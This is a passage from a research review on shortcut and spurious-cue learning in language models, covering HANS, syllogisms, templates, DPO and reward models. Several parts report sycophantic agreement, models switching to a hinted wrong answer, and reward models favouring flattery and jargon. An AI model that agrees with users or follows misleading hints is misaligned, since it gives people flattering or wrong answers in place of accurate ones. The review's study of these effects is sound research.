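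Very small new models can still do little better than guessing on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B.

Syllogisms test for reliance on a different natural cue, the believability of the conclusion. An argument can be valid even if its conclusion is absurd. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared models' answers with both validity and believability. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged validity correctly 99.6% of the time, so the cue could rarely have misled it. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's answers agreed with believability 14.5 points more often than with validity.

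### When longer reasoning makes a cue stronger

Reasoning models may also start with a sensible answer and then shift to using a spurious feature as they reason. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested this on nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In one setup, they asked for a set amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model choose the length, sampled five answers to each question and compared those with shorter and longer reasoning.

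In the task closest to a spurious-cue test, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, while sleep and stress predicted them less well. When the prompt contained no examples, a model had to rely on what it had learned about these relationships in training. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew.

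When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, longer reasoning clearly hurt Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but helped Qwen3-32B, and o3's results were too noisy to show a clear trend. When the models chose the length themselves, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini showed a clear decline.

Eight or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected the drift. The models based their predictions on the grades of the most similar students. Examples had the opposite effect on Llama 2 Chat 70B on HANS, but those examples provided different information. Real grades show directly that study hours matter more than sleep, whereas three random MNLI pairs are unlikely to include one that breaks the overlap rule.

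Another task added irrelevant probability statements or computer code to simple counting questions, such as how many fruits are in "an apple and an orange". The answer was always two. With probability statements added, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all the questions right when it reasoned little or not at all, but only about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own reasoning length and the question included five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from about 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. With computer code as the distraction, o3 became more accurate when it was set to reason more.

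Familiar wording also acted as a cue. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one that mentions the odds of a shared birthday "in a room of n people" and then asks how many rooms there are. Models often tried to solve the famous puzzle instead. Adding more distracting statements tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found the same weakness with 97 well-known puzzles. Leading models solved the originals but did poorly on versions with small edits that made the answer obvious.

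*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a more uniform decline. When distracting text was present, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. Without distracting text, longer reasoning helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

Even if a model's longer answers to a question contain more errors, length may not be the cause, because a confused model may write more. Experiments that set the amount of reasoning avoid this problem, but asking a model to "ultrathink" about two pieces of fruit may suggest that the question is hard. Longer reasoning also does not hurt performance on every task with a known trap. Gema and colleagues found little decline on the *Inverse Scaling* tasks, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

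### Reasoning switched on and off

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a more direct test of whether reasoning protects it from a cue. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this with three Claude models and a Qwen model, all of which had to decide how far to trust a source. With or without reasoning, a source with dubious numbers influenced the models almost as much as one with plausible methods. Reasoning changed the strength of some effects but did not make the models check the numbers.

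Reasoning also did little to protect models when the training data contained the cue. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions about what characters in a story believe, from a dataset that contains shortcuts.

| Accuracy (%) | Same dataset | Different, harder dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, trained to reason first | 93.2 | 31.3 |
| 3B, trained to answer directly | 95.8 | 32.0 |
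| 7B, trained to reason first | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| 7B, trained to answer directly | 96.1 | 34.0 |

On datasets without such shortcuts, training the models to reason first worked best. Here it made no clear difference, and neither did size.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to take an action in response to a spurious cue. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to answer factual questions by searching the web, and some of the questions contained a meaningless tag. When the tag later appeared in maths problems, the agents made many more needless searches. A similar tag in the maths training data did not make them run code needlessly on factual questions. During training, the agents improved steadily at factual questions but hardly at all at maths, so they may have learned to respond to a tag only where they were also learning the task.

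*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models judging other models' answers seem better at ignoring superficial features, such as the answers' order or length, when they reason before judging.

In multiple-choice tests, the answer options can act as a cue. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models often work backwards from the options to justify one of them, and that making them reason before matching their conclusion to an option helps. Models can also use the options in less shallow ways. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the options without the question. Reasoning raised accuracy about half the time, and the written reasoning showed that models sometimes inferred the missing question.

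*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested some of the most recent models on 50 arithmetic problems each, adding misleading framing such as an appeal to authority. GLM-5.3 took the shortcut on five problems and DeepSeek V4 Flash on none. With so few problems, the true rate for GLM-5.3 could be between about 4% and 21%. The suggested answer was correct in all five cases, so a test that counted only wrong answers would have missed the model's reliance on the cue.

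## The same models before and after instruction tuning

With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2 Chat 70B had a gap of 97 points on HANS. That figure can't show whether instruction tuning helped or harmed the model, because Yuan and colleagues did not test its base model. Comparing it with BERT or GPT-3 would not help either, since those models differ from it in much more than tuning. A matched pair removes these differences because both models have the same pretrained weights and only one is tuned further.

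Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning has its own problems. A base model continues text, and without examples in the prompt it often doesn't answer the question. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, notes that developers often mix instruction data into pretraining, so the "before" model may already have had some tuning.

### HANS scores before and after tuning

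*Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested three pairs of models on 1,000 HANS items, half of them entailed. Prompts with examples used 16 other HANS items, with the two labels as balanced as possible. The drop is accuracy on entailed items minus accuracy on non-entailed items, the same calculation as the HEUR score. The last two columns are not in the paper but can be calculated from accuracy and drop.

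| Model | Examples | Accuracy | Drop | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 56.7 | 1.0 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| Alpaca-7B (tuned) | 0 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 35.1 |
| Alpaca-7B (tuned) | 16 | 49.6 | 40.1 | 69.7 | 29.5 |
| T5-XXL | 0 | 69.5 | none | | |
| T5-XXL | 16 | 50.0 | none | | |
| Flan-T5-XXL (tuned) | 0 | 72.6 | 54.8 | 100.0 | 45.2 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (tuned) | 16 | 75.3 | 49.3 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
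| GPT-3 davinci | 16 | 63.0 | none | | |
| ChatGPT (tuned) | 0 | 72.2 | 26.3 | 85.3 | 59.1 |
| ChatGPT (tuned) | 16 | 75.4 | 15.9 | 83.3 | 67.5 |

The tuned model has the larger drop in every pair, and Sun and colleagues conclude that models learn shortcuts during instruction tuning or training on human feedback. But the drop has a different explanation in each pair.

Alpaca could not do the task. With examples, it answered "entailment" to 69.7% of the entailed pairs and 70.5% of the others. This could be reliance on overlap or a habit of answering "entailment". Sun and colleagues tested no low-overlap pairs, which would help distinguish the two.

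LLaMA was close to guessing, so its small drop is not a sign of robustness either. Small base models may need a lot of pretraining before they score above chance on HANS. Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, and its accuracy never rose above chance, even with four examples in the prompt.

Flan-T5's results are the best evidence of a cue. It labelled all the entailed pairs and about half of the others "entailment", so it could partly tell them apart, but its only errors were false predictions of entailment. This pattern resembles that of a fine-tuned encoder, and Flan-T5's accuracy without examples (72.6%) is close to the 71.4% that Tu and colleagues reported for BERT-large.

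Much of the difference in drop between ChatGPT and GPT-3 comes from ChatGPT's better score on entailed pairs. With examples, ChatGPT was right on 67.5% of the pairs that break the rule. GPT-3 had no drop, so it must have been right on at least 63.0% of those pairs and at most 63.0% of the entailed pairs. ChatGPT's drop therefore does not show that tuning made it worse at the pairs that break the rule.

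A model that shows no drop may also be favoring the other label. T5 scored exactly 50.0% with examples, which is what it would get by answering "non-entailment" every time.

### How well the pairs match

LLaMA and Alpaca are the only pair here known to differ only in instruction tuning. Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions with answers. OpenAI has not published everything that changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the changes probably include new pretraining data.

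T5 is a poor example of an untuned model. Google mixed labelled tasks, including MNLI, into the original T5's pretraining, so it can answer NLI questions without examples. Flan-T5 comes from T5 1.1, a later release pretrained without those tasks. If Sun and colleagues used the original T5, as their way of prompting it suggests, the two models don't share pretrained weights. In that case, T5's result would show that a model can train on MNLI and still score 69.5% on HANS without favouring "entailment".

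### Does tuning link the task, the overlap and the label?

Sun and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned BERT learns to link a feature to a label, whereas an instruction-tuned model learns to link a task and a feature to a label, because it trains on many tasks at once. On HANS, the instruction-tuned model would recognize the task as NLI from the prompt's wording, and the task and the overlap between the sentences would together lead it to answer "yes".

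If so, removing part of the link should reduce the drop. The overlap is in the test items and has to stay, so Sun and colleagues removed the other two parts from their ChatGPT prompts. A minimal prompt gives the two sentences and a label without describing the task, and meaningless labels such as A4 and B6 replace "yes" and "no". Each cell shows accuracy, then the drop.

| Prompt and labels | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples |
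|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, yes/no | 72.4 / 20.3 | 72.4 / 23.1 | 72.7 / 26.7 | 76.2 / 24.8 |
| Minimal prompt, yes/no | 70.0 / 18.8 | 71.0 / 28.8 | 74.7 / 15.0 | 77.0 / 2.4 |
| Minimal prompt, A4/B6 | 58.1 / none | 65.6 / 1.6 | 69.9 / 0.6 | 76.1 / 0.5 |
| Ordinary prompt, A4/B6 | 44.7 / none | 69.1 / 0.2 | 74.5 / 1.0 | too long |

With 64 examples, removing both parts cut the drop from 24.8 points to 0.5 and left accuracy almost unchanged. ChatGPT stopped favouring the answer "entailed", but it did not get better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 75.8% on non-entailed pairs and fell from 88.6% to 76.3% on entailed pairs.

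The labels mattered more than the task description. With 16 examples, changing only the labels reduced the drop from 23.1 points to 0.2, while removing only the description increased it to 28.8. Sun and colleagues argue that "yes" and "no" themselves help the model recognize the task. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT may be biased toward "yes" over "no" whatever the overlap, with no such bias between A4 and B6. The experiment can't rule this out, because the overlap never varies.

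Si, Friedman and colleagues compared two GPT-3 versions on prompts whose labels fitted entailment and overlap equally well. The instruction-tuned version followed overlap less often than the base model did, but the two also differed in pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not explain the difference.

Meaningless labels work poorly when the prompt is short. With four examples and the ordinary prompt, accuracy was only 44.7%, and ChatGPT sometimes still answered "yes" or "no" instead of A4 or B6. Sun and colleagues got better results by describing the task only in the first example and using meaningless labels throughout. With four examples, this method gave 73.7% accuracy on HANS, with no drop. On 300 PAWS pairs, it raised accuracy from 79.5% to 85.3% and cut the drop from 21.7 points to 6.0. Telling the model not to focus on word overlap added little.

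### NLI examples in the tuning data

Flan-T5 could have learned the overlap cue the way BERT did, since its tuning data include MNLI. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) uses a version of the Flan recipe whose training tasks include both MNLI and SNLI. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that training on NLI data can also strengthen a model's reliance on other cues, such as word frequency.

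Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 examples that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote, starting from a small set of general instructions, rather than on converted NLI datasets. Some of the examples may still be entailment questions, but Sun and colleagues did not check how many there are or whether they contain the cue. A general tendency to agree, learned from helpful answers to all kinds of requests, would be enough to explain Alpaca's results.

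Bigoulaeva and colleagues have models that could help settle whether the drop depends on NLI data in the tuning set. They tuned Llama 2 13B on several mixtures of tasks, some with NLI datasets and some without, and tested the resulting models on MNLI and a related dataset. Scores tended to fall as the tuning tasks became less like the test, although the trend was not statistically significant. Running the same models on HANS and on low-overlap pairs would provide the needed comparison.

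They call a direct comparison of tuned and base models' scores unfair, because a tuned model has seen thousands of NLI examples and a prompted base model only a few. They looked at correlations instead and found that tuned models tend to do well on the tasks that their base models can do with examples in the prompt. Replacing "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2" lowered the scores of both kinds of model, so base models also use the wording of a prompt to recognize a task.

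### Believable conclusions

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested a cue that allows a better control than HANS does. They asked models whether syllogisms were valid. Some had believable conclusions about real things, such as diamonds, and others used invented words such as "zint" and "thade". For valid arguments, the bias score is

bias = share judged valid with believable conclusions − share judged valid with invented words

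A model that simply says "valid" too often does so in both halves, so the habit largely cancels out. The score rose from −0.03 for T5 1.1 to 0.50 for Flan-T5, and from 0.01 for Mistral 7B to 0.26 for its instruction-tuned version. It also rose from 0.00 for GPT-3 to 0.19 for text-davinci-002, but that difference was not statistically significant. (The paper has a second score for invalid arguments, but its definition and its worked example disagree about which conclusions count.)

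The base models' near-zero belief scores could mean that believability did not affect their answers or that they could not follow the arguments. Adding examples to the prompt did not raise these scores, which is some evidence that the models had not merely failed to understand the format. The tuned models' scores are also ambiguous, because a model may accept a valid argument about diamonds either because the conclusion is believable or because familiar words make the logic easier to follow. Among the GPT-3 versions, accuracy and bias rose together.

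*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the effect of the tuning data from that of the base model. It started with two models that tuning had pushed in opposite directions. On valid arguments, the bias score was 0.50 for tuned T5 and −0.32 for tuned OLMo, an open decoder with 7 billion parameters. The researchers then tuned each base model on the other's instruction data, with three random seeds. Most versions of T5 still had positive scores, and most versions of OLMo still had negative ones. The same tuning data therefore had different effects on different base models, which is hard to explain if the bias comes from the data alone.

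They also compared the models' scores on 32 cognitive biases. The models grouped more clearly by base model (separation score 0.104, on a scale from −1 to 1) than by tuning data (0.028). Both scores are low, so neither factor divides the models cleanly. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that others had tuned on the Tulu 2 or ShareGPT instruction dataset showed the same pattern.

### Llama 3.1 and other recent pairs

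The obvious modern version of the HANS test would compare Llama 3 base and chat models on the same prompts. Madaan and colleagues tested only the base models and left the tuned ones to future work, while Yuan and colleagues tested only chat models. No published study seems to have tested both and reported a separate score for each label.

Recent tests of matched base and tuned models use a different cue, a hint in the prompt that points to a wrong option. Gupta and colleagues compared six base models with their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong option when the hint was added. Restricting the count to questions both models could answer prevents a weak base model from looking robust merely because it guesses.

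The measured effect of tuning depended on the prompt format. When the researchers put the questions in a chat format, tuning seemed to increase switching in four of the six pairs, but four of the base models could barely answer in that format. In plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four pairs that had shown it. Tuning significantly reduced switching in four of the six pairs in plain text. It increased switching in OLMo 2 from 33% to 43%, but that difference was no longer significant when the researchers scored the written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

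A base model needs very little tuning to start following hints in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. On a fixed set of questions with hints, the resulting models chose the suggested wrong option 86% to 94% of the time. Tulu 3, which was tuned from the same base model on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time at the same stage of training. These percentages include questions that the models could not answer correctly without a hint. The lightly tuned models had more such questions, so the comparison overstates how often hints changed their answers. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can start following a cue in chat without seeing that cue in its tuning data.

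The effect of the hint also differs between stages and recipes of instruction tuning. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 are trained first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. From the preference stage to the reinforcement learning stage, the hint's effect on the model's probabilities grew in 12 of 13 tests, significantly in 11 of them. The hint affected Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B about 15 percentage points less than it affected Tulu 3, although both came from the same base model.

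*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's tuning. The ten strongest late heads that respond to a user's opinion had almost the same average effect in both versions (0.117 before and 0.118 after). In the early layers, the ten heads that were strongest after tuning had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the change because it selects the heads that are strongest after tuning, but a line fitted through all the early heads also had a slope of 1.33, where 1 would mean no change. Tuning seems to strengthen mechanisms that the model already developed in pretraining.

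### Tuned and base models on maths problems

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored 32.7 points below its base model when the prompt had no examples, and the tuned Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model, scored 31.2 points below its own. With eight examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama scored 91.5% and its base model 95.4%, a gap of 3.9 points. Base models also scored higher in six of eight pairs on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations.

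These results depend on an unusual comparison. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, and the two kinds of model produced their attempts differently. Base models started each attempt with a different first token, which forces variety, while tuned models produced ordinary random samples. Variety matters a great deal with this measure. If a model has a 12% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and its attempts are independent, it solves

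1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

of the problems. A model that gives the same answer 20 times gains nothing from the extra attempts. Munjal and colleagues make no causal claim about tuning and leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

Tuned models also did much worse on problems altered so that a familiar solution method no longer works. Kimi K2 fell from 94.2% on the Math-500 problems to 76.3% on the altered ones, and Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. The models may have relied on memorized solutions, but the altered problems may also be harder. Showing that tuning is responsible would require a larger drop in the tuned models than in their base models.

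Even that would be evidence of brittleness, not of reliance on a known cue, because the altered problems contain no single feature that points to a wrong answer, as word overlap does in HANS. There is therefore no cue gap to measure. The scores are also uncertain because they depend on the grader. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points with one automatic grader and by 0.8 points with another.

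## Cues learned from the tuning data itself

BERT learned the word-overlap cue from a regularity in MNLI's labelled pairs. Instruction tuning also uses labelled examples, and preference training uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Both kinds of data have their own regularities, which could give a model new cues. HANS scores before and after tuning are weak evidence of whether this happens, because the researchers did not trace the models' errors to particular tuning examples. Experiments that start from a known regularity in the data give more direct evidence.

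### Sentence patterns that identify a subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a cue in the grammar of instructions. Suppose that most geography questions in the training data look like "Where is Paris located?" A model could learn that this sequence of word types (adverb, verb, name, verb) means geography, and answer with a country whatever words fill the pattern. They call such a sequence a syntactic template and the subject area a domain. A template is a possible cue when it is much more common in one domain than in the data as a whole:

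P(template | domain) ≫ P(template)

Suppose 5% of all questions are about geography, and a template appears in 90% of those but in only 5% of questions overall. Then 90% of the questions with that template are about geography, so a model can guess the subject from the template alone.

Shaib and colleagues tested whether a model does this by rewording the training sentences in four ways. These are the versions for the relation between a place (X) and its country (Y).

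| Version | Wording | Template kept | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y | yes | yes |
| Synonym | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to Y | yes | yes |
| Antonym | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with Y | yes | no |
| Disfluent | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under Y | yes | no |
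| Paraphrase | ... a fundamental association exists between X and Y | no | yes |

They also moved facts into sentences for other relations, for example by putting a place and its country into the sentence for an artist's genre. A model that relies on the template should do well with a relation's own sentence, even when the words no longer make sense, and much worse with a sentence borrowed from another relation. The formal measure adds up the probability of the expected answer across all versions, both those that keep the meaning and those that break it, then compares the totals for the relation's own sentence and the borrowed one. These totals can differ widely even if the model gets every meaningless version wrong, so the scores for each version are more informative.

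### Training OLMo 2 on fixed sentences

For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 relations, such as country, occupation and composer, each with its own template. They worded every template neutrally, as in the table above, so that no word gave away the relation. Each cell below shows accuracy in percent with the relation's own template, then with another relation's template.

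| Model | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1B | 91 / 35 | 92 / 35 | 91 / 38 | 14 / 18 | 47 / 42 |
| Base, 7B | 92 / 47 | 92 / 44 | 91 / 45 | 28 / 28 | 60 / 55 |
| Base, 13B | 94 / 37 | 92 / 42 | 92 / 43 | 7 / 9 | 81 / 55 |
| Instruct, 1B | 93 / 42 | 91 / 40 | 90 / 41 | 24 / 25 | 53 / 44 |
| Instruct, 7B | 92 / 51 | 91 / 43 | 90 / 49 | 22 / 27 | 75 / 63 |
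| Instruct, 13B | 94 / 40 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 56 | 13 / 24 | 84 / 50 |

With the exact wording, borrowing a sentence lowered accuracy by 51 points on average. The drop did not shrink with model size, and the 13B models had the largest drops in both groups (57 and 54 points). Starting from an instruction-tuned model made little difference. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction tuning prevents models from learning this kind of cue.

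The models probably learned more about the sentences than their grammatical pattern, because accuracy was never above 28% on the disfluent versions, which keep that pattern. The models may have recognized small words such as "is", "to", "a" and "with", which the antonym sentence above keeps and the disfluent one mostly replaces. The paraphrases also suggest that specific words mattered. They break the pattern but keep phrases such as "fundamental association", and borrowing a paraphrase still lowered the 13B instruct model's accuracy by 34 points.

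The antonym scores are also less surprising than they look. To "lack a detachment" roughly means to be attached, so the sentence in the table arguably keeps its original meaning.

A larger problem is that the wording was neutral, so the model could tell which fact to give only from which sentence was used. When the researchers put Catalonia into the sentence for "instance of", which asks what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province". They expected "Spain" and counted this as an error, but the model had been trained to give that kind of answer to that sentence. The experiment therefore shows that models of all three sizes can learn to connect a form of words with a subject, but not that they would follow the form of a sentence if its meaning conflicted with it.

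### Models tuned on FlanV2

FlanV2, a large instruction-tuning collection, could contain this cue naturally. Its prompts are made by inserting examples from existing datasets into a fixed set of templates, so a prompt's wording can reveal which dataset it came from. Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on FlanV2 data, on four of these datasets: Sentiment140 (sentiment of short messages), E-SNLI (natural language inference), Newsroom (news summaries) and Sensemaking (common sense).

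They could not tell exactly which example had appeared with which template, so they used the model's answers as a guide. A template counted as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly. They left out examples that the model got right with every template. Each cell shows in-domain accuracy, then cross-domain accuracy, in percent.

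| Dataset | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | 85 / 48 | 46 / 33 | 15 / 14 | 59 / 24 |
| E-SNLI | 61 / 46 | 35 / 29 | 33 / 31 | 48 / 43 |
| Newsroom | 53 / 36 | 22 / 18 | 22 / 25 | 66 / 39 |
| Sensemaking | 33 / 10 | 33 / 6 | 42 / 9 | 0 / 0 |

The drops for synonyms are weak evidence because of how the researchers sorted the templates. A model that succeeds or fails with one wording tends to do the same with close variants of it, so any model at all sensitive to phrasing would show a drop.

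The antonym and disfluent versions are a better test. By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on grammar should do well on both in-domain. But on Sentiment140, OLMo's accuracy falls from 85% with synonyms to 46% with antonyms and 15% with disfluent prompts. This is closer to the profile the paper gives for a cue based on particular words. Sensemaking fits the grammatical explanation better, since nonsense in the right pattern worked as well as synonyms, while paraphrases failed completely. But all the Sensemaking scores are low, and the in-domain ones are consistent with a test of only 12 prompts.

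Shaib and colleagues also ran the same test on GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. With synonyms on Sentiment140, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% in-domain and 36% cross-domain, while Llama 4's was 33% on both. They call their results for these models "speculative" because they could not confirm that either had been trained on FlanV2. The samples also seem to have been tiny, since Llama 4's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one-sixth and GPT-4o's are all multiples of one-sixteenth. The study did not cover reasoning models.

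Such a cue would arise from a correlation in labelled data, as the one that misled BERT did. McCoy and colleagues could find the overlap cue by counting pairs in MNLI, but a link between wording and subject may be invisible in any single dataset, because it appears only when one compares that dataset's prompts with those of all the others. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the sentence patterns within each subject, which would supply the exceptions that fixed templates lack.

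A cue can also spread from one task to another in reinforcement learning, as the tag in *Spurious Tool Use* did. When the tag appeared in maths problems, the paper's measure of needless search calls rose by 19.9 on DeepMath and 39.2 on GSM8K.

### How preference training can pick up a cue

In the older method of preference training, developers first train a reward model to score answers as people would, then train the chat model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to the same prompt, its loss is

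loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π₀(y₋) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, but it contains no information about why that answer was better.

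Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when DPO will give weight to a spurious feature. They used a simplified model that scores an answer by adding up its features, and assumed that the model has not yet moved far from its starting point. With one feature for quality (q) and one cue (c), their solution reduces to

weight on cue = (2/β) × (V_q m_c − C m_q) / (V_q V_c − C²)

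The symbols are computed from two differences, one in quality and one in the cue, each equal to the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's. The two m's are the averages of these differences, the two V's are the averages of their squares, and C is the average of their product. A cue can gain weight because preferred answers have more of it (m_c) or because it varies together with quality (C).

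An invented example gives a sense of the size. Let every difference be +1 or −1. Quality favours the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and length favours it in 70%, independently of each other. Then m_q = 0.6, m_c = 0.4, C = 0.24 and both V's are 1. Leaving out the factor 2/β, the weight on length is

(0.4 − 0.24 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.24²) ≈ 0.27

and the weight on quality is about 0.53. The model gives length half as much weight as quality. A larger sample of the same kind of pairs would not change this, because the formula contains only averages, and more data just makes the averages more precise.

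If quality favoured the preferred answer in every pair in the example, C would equal m_c and the weight on length would be exactly zero, so the cue would be harmless. A cue that correlates with the label therefore gets weight only if it helps predict people's choices beyond what the model can already predict from quality. Length does this when people like long answers for their own sake, or when the model cannot judge quality well and length is a useful substitute.

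The source of the answers can also create cues. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, any consistent difference between their answers predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared such data with answers from a larger pool of models ranked by a judge. The training measures differed substantially, although the prompts and the difference in quality were the same. The paper infers that DPO was exploiting signals other than the intended preference. This evidence is indirect, since the measures do not identify those signals.

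### Hotels, emojis and tied answers

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (*Selective Tie Learning*, 2026) tested this more directly by training Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with DPO on two tasks with planted cues. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term, but in training seven irrelevant fields, such as building age, also usually indicated which hotel was better. In the second, the safer of two answers was always the preferred one, and it usually contained more emojis. The test sets reversed both cues.

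The researchers then added ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the cue. The two hotels in a tie had the same price, distance and stars but different irrelevant fields, and an emoji tie was the same safe answer with and without its emojis. Each answer was equally likely to be labeled the "winner", so the cue did not predict the label in these pairs. The table shows accuracy on the cue-reversed test sets with 500 ties.

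| Choice of ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6 | 59.3 |
| Where the model had the strongest preference | 92.1 | 68.4 |

The second method trains a model without ties, then picks the ties on which that model most strongly favors one of the two answers, because there is nothing to correct when it favors neither answer. On hotels, 300 ties chosen this way worked better than 750 random ones.

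Since the added pairs differed only in the cue, the improvement is good evidence that DPO had taught the model to use it. Ties work much like the exceptions in MNLI, but here the researchers had to know the cue to make them. On emojis, accuracy was only 68.4% even with the better method, compared with 50% for guessing. All these results come from a 1-billion-parameter model, so they can't show the effect of model size.

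### Natural cues in reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for natural cues in preference data and in the reward models trained on it. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

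The team then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), changing as little else as possible. People and four Skywork-trained reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) chose between the version with more of the feature and the version with less. Averaged across the five features, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

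On average, the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the two correlations have opposite signs. The strength of a cue in the training data also did not determine how often the models disagreed with people. Structure had the larger of the two imbalances reported above, yet the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the structure pairs, because people like lists too. For jargon, where the imbalance was small, they disagreed on more than half.

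The models' preference for jargon might have come from pretraining, so these results do not prove that the Skywork data caused it. A second round of training shows that the data can at least change the preference. The researchers added pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already favoured flattery less than people did before this training, so training them to reject it moved them further from human judgements.

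### Does size help in preference training?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of model sizes. They trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, labelled by votes. Longer answers tended to get more votes, and the models at first relied on length more than the votes justified. This reliance tended to fall as the models grew and were trained on more data.

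Part of that fall follows from higher accuracy, because a model that predicts the votes better must also come closer to the weaker correlation between the votes and length. But the trend is also supported by another result, in which the 72B model chose shorter answers than the 7B model when picking the best of 256 answers to a question.

Much as Tu and colleagues described for BERT and RoBERTa, the models learned the common pattern first and the exceptions later. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won and 57% on pairs where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose slowly throughout training.

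More data helped here, but it does not help in the theory of Moya and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because the theory describes a model with fixed features, where training can only change the weight given to each one. A large network can also learn better measures of quality, which makes length less useful for prediction. The OLMo 2 models had no opportunity to do this, because their tuning data paired each relation with its own template without exception.

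### Supervised tuning or preference training?

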